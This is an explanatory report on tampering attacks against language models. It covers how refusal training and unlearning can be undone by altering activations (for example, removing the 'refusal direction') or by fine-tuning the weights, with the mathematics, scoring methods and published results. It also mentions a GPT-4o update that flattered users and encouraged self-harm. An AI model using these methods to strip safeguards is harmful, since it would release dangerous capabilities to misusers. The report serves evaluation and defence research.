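# Latent-space attacks and fine-tuning attacks on language models: how they differ and what each can reveal

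## Refusals, unlearning and the access each attack needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which stay fixed while people use the model. As it runs, the model also computes temporary numbers called activations. Someone who wants an answer that the developer has tried to block can reword the request, which is a prompt attack. A latent-space attack instead alters the activations during a run and leaves the weights unchanged. A weight-space attack alters the weights, in most studies by fine-tuning, which is a short period of further training. Researchers call both latent-space and weight-space attacks tampering attacks. Some people use them to misuse openly published models, and evaluators use them to find out what a safeguard did to the model.

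### From text to activations and back

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of similar layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of several thousand numbers for each one, its embedding. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its own output:

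new *h* = old *h* + *f*(old *h* here and at earlier positions; the layer's weights)

In each layer, *f* first uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions, then uses a feed-forward network to transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another weight matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

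An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a text. Activations depend only on the text and the weights, and the model discards them when the run ends. If an attacker alters an activation at some layer, all later layers work with the altered vector, but the next run is unaffected. Changing the weights instead affects every run on every text.

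### What refusal training and unlearning remove

Language models are pretrained on text from across the internet, including harmful material. Developers then add safeguards, most commonly refusal training, in which they fine-tune the model on examples of harmful requests being refused and on human judgements that favour such replies. This removes a behaviour, but a model that declines to explain a dangerous procedure may still be able to explain it. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) describes such capabilities as latent, meaning that they remain in the network after safety training and can surface under unforeseen attacks or when someone modifies the model.

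Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself from a model. It became popular as a response to privacy rules, and most early methods tried to erase particular records or facts. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied it to whole fields of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. They argued that adversarial prompts can bypass a refusal, but a model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it even when the refusal fails.

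Their method fine-tunes the model with a loss that acts on activations instead of on output text. It needs a "forget" set of hazardous texts *x*<sub>f</sub> and a "retain" set of harmless texts *x*<sub>r</sub>, and it minimises, on average over the texts,

‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*<sub>f</sub>) − (*h*<sub>old</sub>(*x*<sub>f</sub>) + *c*·*v*)‖² + *α*‖*h*<sub>new</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *h*<sub>old</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>)‖²

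Here *h*<sub>old</sub> and *h*<sub>new</sub> are the activations at one chosen layer before and after unlearning, *v* is a direction, and *c* and *α* set the strength of the two terms. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text away from their old values, and the second keeps activations on harmless text close to their old values. Li and colleagues called this version CUT and took *v* from the difference between prompts that cast the model as a novice and as an expert in the subject. Later papers test a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which keeps the two-part loss but pushes the hazardous activations towards a random vector. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the effect as a perturbation confined to a narrow window of layers. Li and colleagues updated the weights of only three layers, so most of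 the network stayed as it was, along with whatever it stores about biology.

The first results suggested that such training deletes knowledge rather than disrupting the model's access to it. On the biology test of Li and colleagues, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though the loss was large on the topics nearest to the hazard, virology and computer security. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance. Finally, they ran an automated search for adversarial prompts on a 34-billion-parameter model. The search broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but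 the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

These results don't settle whether the method removed the knowledge. The prompt search covered only one question from each of the two fields. A failed probe shows that a linear classifier cannot read the answer from activations the method deliberately disturbed, but the weights may still store it. A year later, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) restored much of the lost accuracy with at most a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

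If unlearning has only made knowledge inaccessible, perturbing the activations or briefly fine-tuning the model on unrelated text may restore it. If the knowledge is gone, an attacker has to supply it again. A fine-tuning attack can elicit knowledge the model still has or teach it knowledge it has lost, depending on the training data.

### Who can run which attack

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by how much of the system an auditor can reach. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of the output tokens. White-box access includes weights, activations and gradients (the derivatives an optimiser uses to work out which way to change a number). In their scheme, both latent-space attacks and fine-tuning need white-box access,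 or at least an interface that lets the auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead lists custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access, next to source code and documentation. Neither scheme has a separate category for commercial fine-tuning services, whose customers change weights they never see, a difficulty that sorting by situation avoids.

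| Access | Latent-space attack | Fine-tuning attack | Fate of the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | No | No | None exists |
| Fine-tuning service | No | Yes, within the provider's rules on data and method | Stays on the provider's machines |
| Downloaded or stolen weights | Yes | Yes | The attacker can copy it and pass it on |
| Evaluator with full access | Yes | Yes | Stays under the developer's control, if the terms of access hold |

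Prompt attacks are possible in all four situations. A latent-space attack requires the most control while the model is in use, because the attacker has to intervene in the computation each time the model runs. However, some changes to activations have an exact equivalent in the weights, so an attacker can make them permanently. Fine-tuning requires more at the start, namely data and a training run. After that, the altered model runs like any other, and a recipient can use it without knowing how the safeguard was removed.

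The third row is the hardest for a provider to defend against. A company that runs its own model can filter inputs and outputs, withdraw a version that misbehaves, and screen the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, though customers can disguise harmful data. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall copies already on other people's machines.

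Evaluators seldom have the access in the fourth row. Outside parties often get only a black-box interface, at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. They can also have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in November 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), source code and training data, as each evaluation requires. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property, and that it decides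 in advance which models Transluce, another of the four, can examine. An assessor can use a checkpoint for both kinds of tampering only if the terms allow them to alter its activations and train it.

### How studies score an attack

Attacks on refusals are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets at least one reply that a judge counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model, so two papers that both report 90% may have measured different things. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight prompt attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each. One attack, which translates the request into a language with little training data, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that the reply contained no refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when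 a model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies to this attack merely translated the request back into English.

The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>, so an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Repeated sampling can produce harmful replies even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B the same 50 unaltered requests a hundred times each, and half of the requests got at least one harmful reply according to the stricter judge. Harmful replies in a tampering study can be attributed to the tampering only if they exceed this kind of baseline.

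The stricter judge in that experiment followed the StrongREJECT scoring rules, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A grading model first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

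where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with ratings of 4 and 3 gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal gets 0, and so does a willing reply with nothing in it. Against human ratings of 1,361 replies, the phrase-matching method overshot by 0.48 on average on this scale; the StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.01.

Testing unlearning requires measuring what a model knows. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, uses four-choice questions and takes the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A to D gets the highest score. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) puts the test set at 1,273 questions, so a model that guesses at random should score within about 2.4 percentage points of 25% in 95% of cases. Small recoveries after an attack are therefore hard to tell from noise. The questions test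 knowledge close to the most dangerous material but deliberately leave that material out. Li and colleagues therefore read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to make a weapon. They don't read a high score as proof of danger, since a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

An attack can also damage the model's abilities, and neither kind of score shows this by itself. Souly and colleagues found such damage from prompt attacks on 2024 models. They applied 37 attacks to a model that did not refuse, so that any change in score had to come from ability, and they used the same attacks to wrap ordinary MMLU questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at getting past refusals tended to make the answers worse. Tampering can do at least as much damage, because a large change to the activations or a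 careless training run can leave a model that produces nonsense. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counts the nonsense as a successful attack, while on WMDP-Bio the same nonsense scores near 25%, which looks as if the unlearning withstood the attack. Testing general ability after the attack, for example on MMLU, exposes both mistakes, but many studies run such a test only on the defended model before they attack it.

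### Two reasons to attack one's own model

Che and colleagues give evaluators two reasons to tamper with a model. The simpler one applies to models whose weights are public or might be stolen, and to models that customers can fine-tune. A real attacker could tamper with these models directly, so a test that uses only prompts misses that threat. Attacks used for this purpose should be realistic, with a budget, data and skill that a misuser could have.

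The other reason to run these attacks applies even to a model that outsiders can reach only through text. Testing with prompts can reveal failures, but the worst failure found is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Testers can't try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>100</sup> strings of twenty tokens. Che and colleagues borrow an approach from structural engineering, where designers test a building under loads well above any they expect. They argue that if a capability comes back after a small change to activations or weights, it was still in the model, and some untried prompt might reach it too. This argument doesn't require an attack that users of the service could carry out. It does require evidence that models which fail easily under tampering are also the ones that later fail under new prompts. It also requires some assurance that the attack drew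 out an existing capability rather than adding a new one.

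## What each attack changes, in mathematics

The kind and number of values an attacker may change partly determine whether a tampering attack can add a capability or only bring out one the model already has. Latent-space and fine-tuning attacks differ in both, though some changes fit either description.

### Changing the activations

Let *h* be the activation at one layer and one token position. The basic latent-space attack replaces it with

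*h*′ = *h* + *d*, where ‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε*

and lets the later layers continue from *h*′. To find *d*, the attacker chooses examples of the output they want and defines a loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce that output. They then move *d* step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, and shorten it whenever its length exceeds the limit *ε*. An embedding attack works in the same way at the input layer, where the attacker can shift the embeddings of existing tokens or place extra vectors in front of the text. Researchers call such extra vectors a soft prompt.

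Limiting the length of the added vector keeps the activations near values that the later layers can handle. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added vectors of increasing size to activations in two open models of 9 and 7 billion parameters. The models' preference for the target concept at first grew roughly in proportion to the vector's size, then levelled off. Their ability to write a coherent, relevant answer was highest when the vector was close to zero and fell as it grew. Xu and colleagues suggest that large vectors push activations out of the region where training has made the later layers reliable. They support this with curves fitted to the measurements. The same curves appeared when they scaled up changes to the weights, so the damage isn't limited to changes in activations.

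An attacker can also use a new *d* for each text or a single *d* for all texts. A separate *d* for each test question has thousands of adjustable numbers and could force the model to output the letter B whether or not it knows the answer. Che and colleagues therefore optimised each of their attacks to work on any prompt, so that a higher score would reflect knowledge in the model.

Direction removal needs no such optimisation once the attacker has a direction. Let *r* be a vector of length 1 along which the activations for refused and answered requests differ. The attack subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *r*:

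*h*′ = *h* − *r*(*r*·*h*)

Take an activation with only two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), and *r* = (0.6, 0.8). Then *r*·*h* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part along *r* is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and

*h*′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along *r*, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. If the later layers use that component to determine whether the model refuses, their input for that decision is now zero for every request. The attack subtracts an amount that varies with *h*, whereas a constant *d* shifts every activation equally. An activation already at right angles to *r* doesn't change.

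### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning repeats one operation on each weight matrix *W*:

*W* ← *W* − *η* ∇<sub>*W*</sub>*L*(*W*; batch)

Here *L* is the loss on a small batch of training texts, and it measures only how well the model fits them. The gradient ∇<sub>*W*</sub>*L* gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers therefore trains the model directly to comply, whereas any drop in refusals after fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles is a side effect of training the model to predict those articles.

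LoRA reduces the number of values to train. The attacker freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

For a matrix *W* that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers, *B* is 4,096 by *k* and *A* is *k* by 4,096, where *k* is the rank. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, which is 1/128 of the 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 in *W*. In the usual version *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Because the rank is *k*, the change *BA* can depend on only *k* independent features of the input and can alter the output in only *k* independent directions. Attackers usually train a pair like this for each of many matrices, so the number of trained values in a whole model is much larger.

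A latent-space attack can involve as many numbers as a fine-tuning attack. In a model of this width, a single added vector has 4,096 numbers, but a soft prompt of 32 vectors has 131,072, the same as the LoRA pair above.

### Direction removal stored in the weights

A layer adds its output to the residual stream by multiplying some internal vector *x* by an output matrix *W*. Removing the direction *r* from that output gives

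*Wx* − *r*(*r*·*Wx*) = (*I* − *rr*<sup>T</sup>)*Wx*

where *I* is the identity matrix and *rr*<sup>T</sup> is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along *r*. The attacker can therefore compute *W*′ = (*I* − *rr*<sup>T</sup>)*W* once, save it in place of *W*, and run the model normally. In the two-number example, suppose *x* = (1, 1) and *W* has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that *Wx* = (2, 1). The edited matrix has rows (0.64, 0.16) and (−0.48, −0.12), and it maps *x* to (0.8, −0.6), the vector that the attack on activations produced.

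To reproduce direction removal throughout the residual stream, the attacker has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding table, as well as any biases (constants that a layer adds to its output). These edits have the same effect because removing *r* from a sum is the same as removing it from each part. The match is not exact if a model rescales a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Gemma's blocks, for example, normalise the feed-forward network's input and output, according to *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025). Removing *r* at only one layer also differs from editing all the matrices, because later layers may write *r* back into the stream.

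The edit has the form of a rank-1 LoRA update. It changes the matrix by −*rr*<sup>T</sup>*W*, which equals *BA* if *B* is the column −*r* and *A* is the row *r*<sup>T</sup>*W*. Fine-tuning at rank 1 could in principle produce the same weights, so someone who receives the finished model can't always tell from the weights whether the attacker trained or calculated them.

The boundary between the two kinds of attack is therefore not sharp, and researchers draw it in different places. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the removal permanently into a layer's output matrices but call it an inference-time attack that needs no fine-tuning. This report likewise separates the two by whether the attacker trains weights on data. Direction removal in either form counts as a latent-space attack, because the attacker computes *r*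 from activations and doesn't use a loss to adjust the weights.

| Change | Formula | Numbers to choose at width 4,096 | Trains weights on data? | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added vector | *h* + *d* | 4,096 | No | Latent-space |
| Direction removal during a run | *h* − *r*(*r*·*h*) | 4,096 | No | Latent-space |
| Direction removal stored in one matrix | (*I* − *rr*<sup>T</sup>)*W* | 4,096 | No | Latent-space |
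| LoRA at rank 16, one matrix | *W* + *BA* | 131,072 | Yes | Weight-space |
| Full fine-tuning, one matrix | repeated gradient steps on *W* | 16,777,216 | Yes | Weight-space |

Two cases fit this rule badly. The first is pruning, which sets weights with low importance scores to zero without training the rest. Che and colleagues class it as a weight-space attack, as this report does, although it isn't fine-tuning. The second is adding a constant vector to a layer's output for every text. As Xu and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, so optimising the vector is the same calculation as training only the bias. It counts as fine-tuning here only if the attacker trains the bias as a stored parameter.

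### What an embedding attack can reach

Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, so every prompt of *n* tokens corresponds to a list of *n* points in embedding space. An embedding attack that can put any vectors at those *n* positions can choose these points too. The lowest loss it could achieve is therefore at least as low as that of the best token prompt of the same length:

inf<sub>vectors</sub> *L* ≤ min<sub>tokens</sub> *L*

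where inf is the lowest value that the loss can approach. Anything that a prompt can make the model do, some choice of vectors can do as well. The converse fails, because almost no list of vectors matches a list of tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, extend the ordering one step further, to prefix-tuning, a method that Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). Prefix-tuning puts trainable vectors in front of the text at every layer instead of only at the input. Any soft prompt is a special case, with the deeper vectors set to whatever the model would have computed.

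Even at one position, choosing a continuous vector allows much more freedom than choosing a token. A deterministic model can give at most one continuation for each first token. Petrov and colleagues fed each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens to the model and got 24,426 different continuations. When they replaced the token with a continuous vector and varied it, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, without searching exhaustively.

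Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, compared soft prompts with token prompts in a setting where they could check every token prompt. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with unknown bias, then looked for a six-position prefix to prepare them for a coin that lands on one side 20% of the time. With two possible tokens, there are only 64 token prefixes. A soft prompt of the same length outperformed all of them and made the predictions optimal.

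These results suggest a use for embedding attacks in evaluation. If no embedding attack can produce a behaviour, no prompt of that length can either. But the inequality is about the best vectors that exist, and an actual experiment can lose the guarantee in several ways:

- A limit on length may exclude the useful points. If the attack starts from one token's embedding and may move only a distance *ε*, most other tokens can lie beyond its reach.
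- A fixed position restricts the attack. A prompt of *n* tokens affects all *n* positions from the input layer onwards, and a change to one activation at one middle layer generally cannot imitate that.
- The optimiser may stop at a poor solution. Its failure leaves open whether a better choice of vectors exists, or even whether a token prompt works.
- The comparison may be uneven. A soft prompt that has to work on every question covers token prompts that also stay the same for every question. It doesn't cover prompts that someone writes for one particular question.

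The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) similarly cautions that although proofs show a prefix can approximate any continuous function, training won't necessarily find that prefix.

Fine-tuning never had this guarantee. The attacker trains the model on some set of texts for some number of steps, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the resulting model will comply at least as much as the original does under its worst prompt. Even if a model still refuses after fine-tuning, an untried prompt may succeed on the original. Fine-tuning may do better than prompts in practice, but only measurements can establish that.

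### What a prefix cannot change in attention

A continuous prefix can reach more than any token prompt, but the weights still limit what it does. Petrov and colleagues derive one such limit from the formula for attention. When a layer processes position *i*, it gives each position *j* a share of attention

*A*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>·*Hx*<sub>*j*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*m*</sub> exp(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>·*Hx*<sub>*m*</sub>)

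where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the layer's input at position *i* and *H* combines two of its weight matrices and a constant. The output *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the sum of the vectors *Vx*<sub>*j*</sub>, weighted by these shares, with *V* another weight matrix. A prefix vector *p* in front of the text adds one term to the denominator and leaves the numerators for the text alone. If position *i* gives the prefix a share *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

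*A*′<sub>*ij*</sub> = (1 − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>)*A*<sub>*ij*</sub>  and  *t*′<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*Vp* + (1 − *a*<sub>*i*</sub>)*t*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose a position divides its attention 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among three words, and a prefix takes half of that attention. The words are left with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first still gets twice as much as the second. The prefix can draw attention away from the text and push the output towards the fixed vector *Vp*, but it can't change how the layer divides the remaining attention among the words. With *n* prefix vectors, the push can point anywhere in a space of up to *n* dimensions. Fine-tuning can change the ratios between the words because it can change *H*.

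Petrov and colleagues illustrated the difference with a one-layer model trained to sort ten digits in ascending order, which reached 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix gave 0% because the model kept attending to the smallest digits first. When they instead trained a model on ascending order, descending order and two forms of addition together, a prefix could make it perform any one of the four tasks with at least 90% accuracy. A longer prefix made a 40-layer model combine two of the tasks, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy.

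The prefix scored 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs. In a smaller four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA scored 92% on the same task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%. The number of trainable values therefore doesn't explain the gap.

The formula depends on assumptions that matter for real attacks. It assumes that the prefix leaves a layer's other inputs unchanged, which is certain only at the first layer. From the second layer on, the prefix has already altered those inputs, and attention can shift. The paper's analysis of a second layer leaves out feed-forward networks, skip connections and normalisation. In that simplified case, a prefix adds terms that depend on one text position at a time, while fine-tuning can change how pairs of positions interact. The limit doesn't cover soft prompts placed after the text, and most of the experiments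 used toy models.

Nor does the limit apply to an attack that shifts the activations of the text itself. If the attacker adds the same *d* to every position just before the attention calculation, the score for positions *i* and *j* becomes

(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *d*)·*H*(*x*<sub>*j*</sub> + *d*) = *x*<sub>*i*</sub>·*Hx*<sub>*j*</sub> + *x*<sub>*i*</sub>·*Hd* + *d*·*Hx*<sub>*j*</sub> + *d*·*Hd*

For a given *i*, the terms *x*<sub>*i*</sub>·*Hd* and *d*·*Hd* are the same for every *j*, so they cancel in the division. The term *d*·*Hx*<sub>*j*</sub> remains, so the attack can move attention from one word to another within the same layer.

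*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes how much the limit matters in practice. In its experiments, prefixes substantially changed the attention patterns of language models, and longer prefixes changed them more, so it concludes that prefix-tuning performs poorly for some other reason. These results are compatible with the formula, since a prefix that takes a large share of attention changes the overall pattern even when the ratios within the text stay fixed. But they count against using the one-layer result to predict what a prefix can do in a large model. Petrov and colleagues also became more cautious. Their first version called prefixes strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, but the final abstract replaces "strictly" with "potentially".

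They also concluded that if a prompt can only bring out or combine existing skills, the success of adversarial prompts shows that safety training has hidden the harmful skills rather than removed them. This is plausible for token prompts, though a long prompt can supply facts the model lacks. The inference is weaker for unrestricted continuous vectors. Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a suitable soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. Such a layer has no knowledge to bring out, so everything specific to the function comes from the prompt.

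This doesn't contradict the limit on attention. In Hsu and Lai's set-up the text is a single position, so there are no ratios within it to preserve, and the prompt supplies as many directions as it has vectors. For longer inputs, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs datasets that a given single layer cannot memorise with a prompt of any length. Genewein and colleagues found another limit when they trained networks on coins of every bias and then tried to adapt them to a mixture of two coins. Fine-tuning the weights could do this optimally, but no prefix could, because evidence in a prefix tends to narrow the prediction to one coin.

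Hsu and Lai's construction needs more and longer prompt vectors to achieve a closer approximation, which is a reason to limit the length of *d*. In their simplest setting, for a smooth enough function on a two-dimensional surface, using a hundred times as many vectors reduces the error bound about tenfold but makes the bound on each vector's length ten times larger. Another construction may need fewer or shorter vectors. Still, a small perturbation that works on many unseen questions is better evidence of existing knowledge than a long soft prompt of unrestricted vectors.

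### How closely steering matches fine-tuning

Steering means changing a model's activations to control it, whether or not the aim is an attack. A steering change can be built into fixed weights exactly when it multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant, using the same matrix and constant for every input. Removing a direction and adding a constant vector both meet this condition, but a perturbation that the attacker optimises separately for each text generally doesn't.

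Even then, an exact weight change exists for one input at a time. *Learning without training* (2025) proves this for the effect of a piece of context on a simplified transformer block. Let *u* be the vector that reaches a weight matrix *W* without the context, and *u* + *δ* the vector with it. The change

*M* = (*Wδ*)*u*<sup>T</sup> / ‖*u*‖²

satisfies (*W* + *M*)*u* = *W*(*u* + *δ*), so the modified weights give the same output without the context. *M* has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token position and to blocks with realistic skip connections, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* extends it to Gemma-style blocks, provided that certain intermediate values aren't zero. But *M* contains *u* and *δ*, which change with the query and the token.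 One weight edit that matches a prompt on one query can be wrong on the next, so the theorem doesn't turn a prompt attack into a single altered model.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask how closely steering can imitate fine-tuning on all inputs. They approximate a feed-forward network's output to first order in small changes. Steering the input by Δ*h* adds terms containing *W*Δ*h*, and fine-tuning adds terms of the same form containing (Δ*W*)*h*. These terms are equal when *W*Δ*h* = (Δ*W*)*h* for each of the matrices applied to the input. Fine-tuning also changes the network's output matrix, which steering at the input can't reproduce but steering after the network can. In their measurements on one model, the feed-forward network accounted for only 40 to 70% of the size of a block's output, so they moved the steering to the end of the block,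 where it can also change the contributions from attention and the skip connection.

Steering trained at that point came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, averaged over ordinary tasks, while training 0.04% as many parameters. But the steering vector is a trained function of the activation, so it is more flexible than the constant *d* of many attacks.

Fine-tuning and steering differ when the changes are larger. Consider a block that computes *x* + *F*(*x*), where *x* is a single number passing through the skip connection and *F*(*x*) is *x* if positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target is the absolute value of *x*. Fine-tuning the output weight can only rescale *F*, giving *x* + *cF*(*x*), which is −1 at *x* = −1 for any *c*. Linear steering at the end of the block rescales the whole sum, so changing the output at *x* = −1 from −1 to 1 also changes the output at *x*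 = 1 from 2 to −2. Using both together can give −*x* + 2*F*(*x*), which is correct for every *x*. Adila and colleagues prove a general version of this, again with the inner features *F* held fixed, and in their experiments training both kinds of change improved on either alone by up to 3.8%. A model that resists changes to its activations at one layer may therefore still be vulnerable to fine-tuning, and vice versa.

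## Experiments that change activations

Direction removal needs the least compute of the latent-space attacks, because an attacker can calculate the direction from average activations, without gradients. Embedding attacks and other optimised perturbations need gradients at every step. Their successes are also harder to interpret, because the perturbation itself can contain part of the answer.

### Removing and adding the refusal direction

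In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues tested direction removal on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a few hundred harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation on the harmless ones from the average on the harmful ones. They did this at many layers and positions to get a set of candidate directions, then tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that worked best. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and other behaviour had to stay much the same.

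They then tested both removing and adding the chosen direction. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but with the direction removed, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. On 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction made the models refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The removal test alone could not rule out that the edit had damaged something more general that refusals depend on. The second test shows that the direction can trigger a refusal even when nothing in the request calls for one.

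To compare direction removal with prompt attacks, Arditi and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own judging model. Direction removal succeeded on 78 to 84% of them in three Qwen models. On the two smaller models, it did about as well as an attack that searches for a separate nonsense suffix for each request. The results for Llama 2 depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. With the default safety instructions, removal succeeded on 22.6% of requests in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.4% in the 70-billion one. Without them, the rates were 79.9% and 62.9%. The higher figures are more relevant to misuse, since anyone with the weights can omit the system prompt.

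The edit did little harm to general ability. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 percentage points, and scores on school mathematics changed by −0.7 to +1.5 points. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

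These results are good evidence that refusal training leaves the underlying capability intact. The direction came from instructions alone, without any harmful answers, so the details in the model's answers had to come from its own weights. The attack also cost less than $5 in compute for a 70-billion-parameter model. However, the judges only classified the answers as harmful or not, and nobody checked whether they were factually correct.

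Arditi and colleagues also studied how a prompt attack works inside Qwen 1.8B. They measured the model's activations with and without an adversarial suffix that bypassed refusals. With the suffix, several important attention heads attended less to the harmful instruction, and the activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of a harmless request. So at least one prompt attack disables refusal by suppressing the same direction that direction removal erases, though they tested only one suffix on one small model.

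### Whether refusal has one direction or several

A direction that controls refusal need not represent refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", since they had contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction just after it. They also found that a model could still represent a request as harmful while an attack suppressed the refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reduces the ambiguity by contrasting prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. Adding and removing the resulting direction had the expected effects on refusal in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

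*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to search for directions instead of averaging activations. The training loss favored directions whose removal made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and whose addition made it refuse harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing these directions bypassed refusals about as well as removing directions found by averaging, but lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less on average.

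The same search found more than one direction per model. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for what they call cones, which are sets of perpendicular directions where every mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the mixtures worked badly as the number of dimensions grew.

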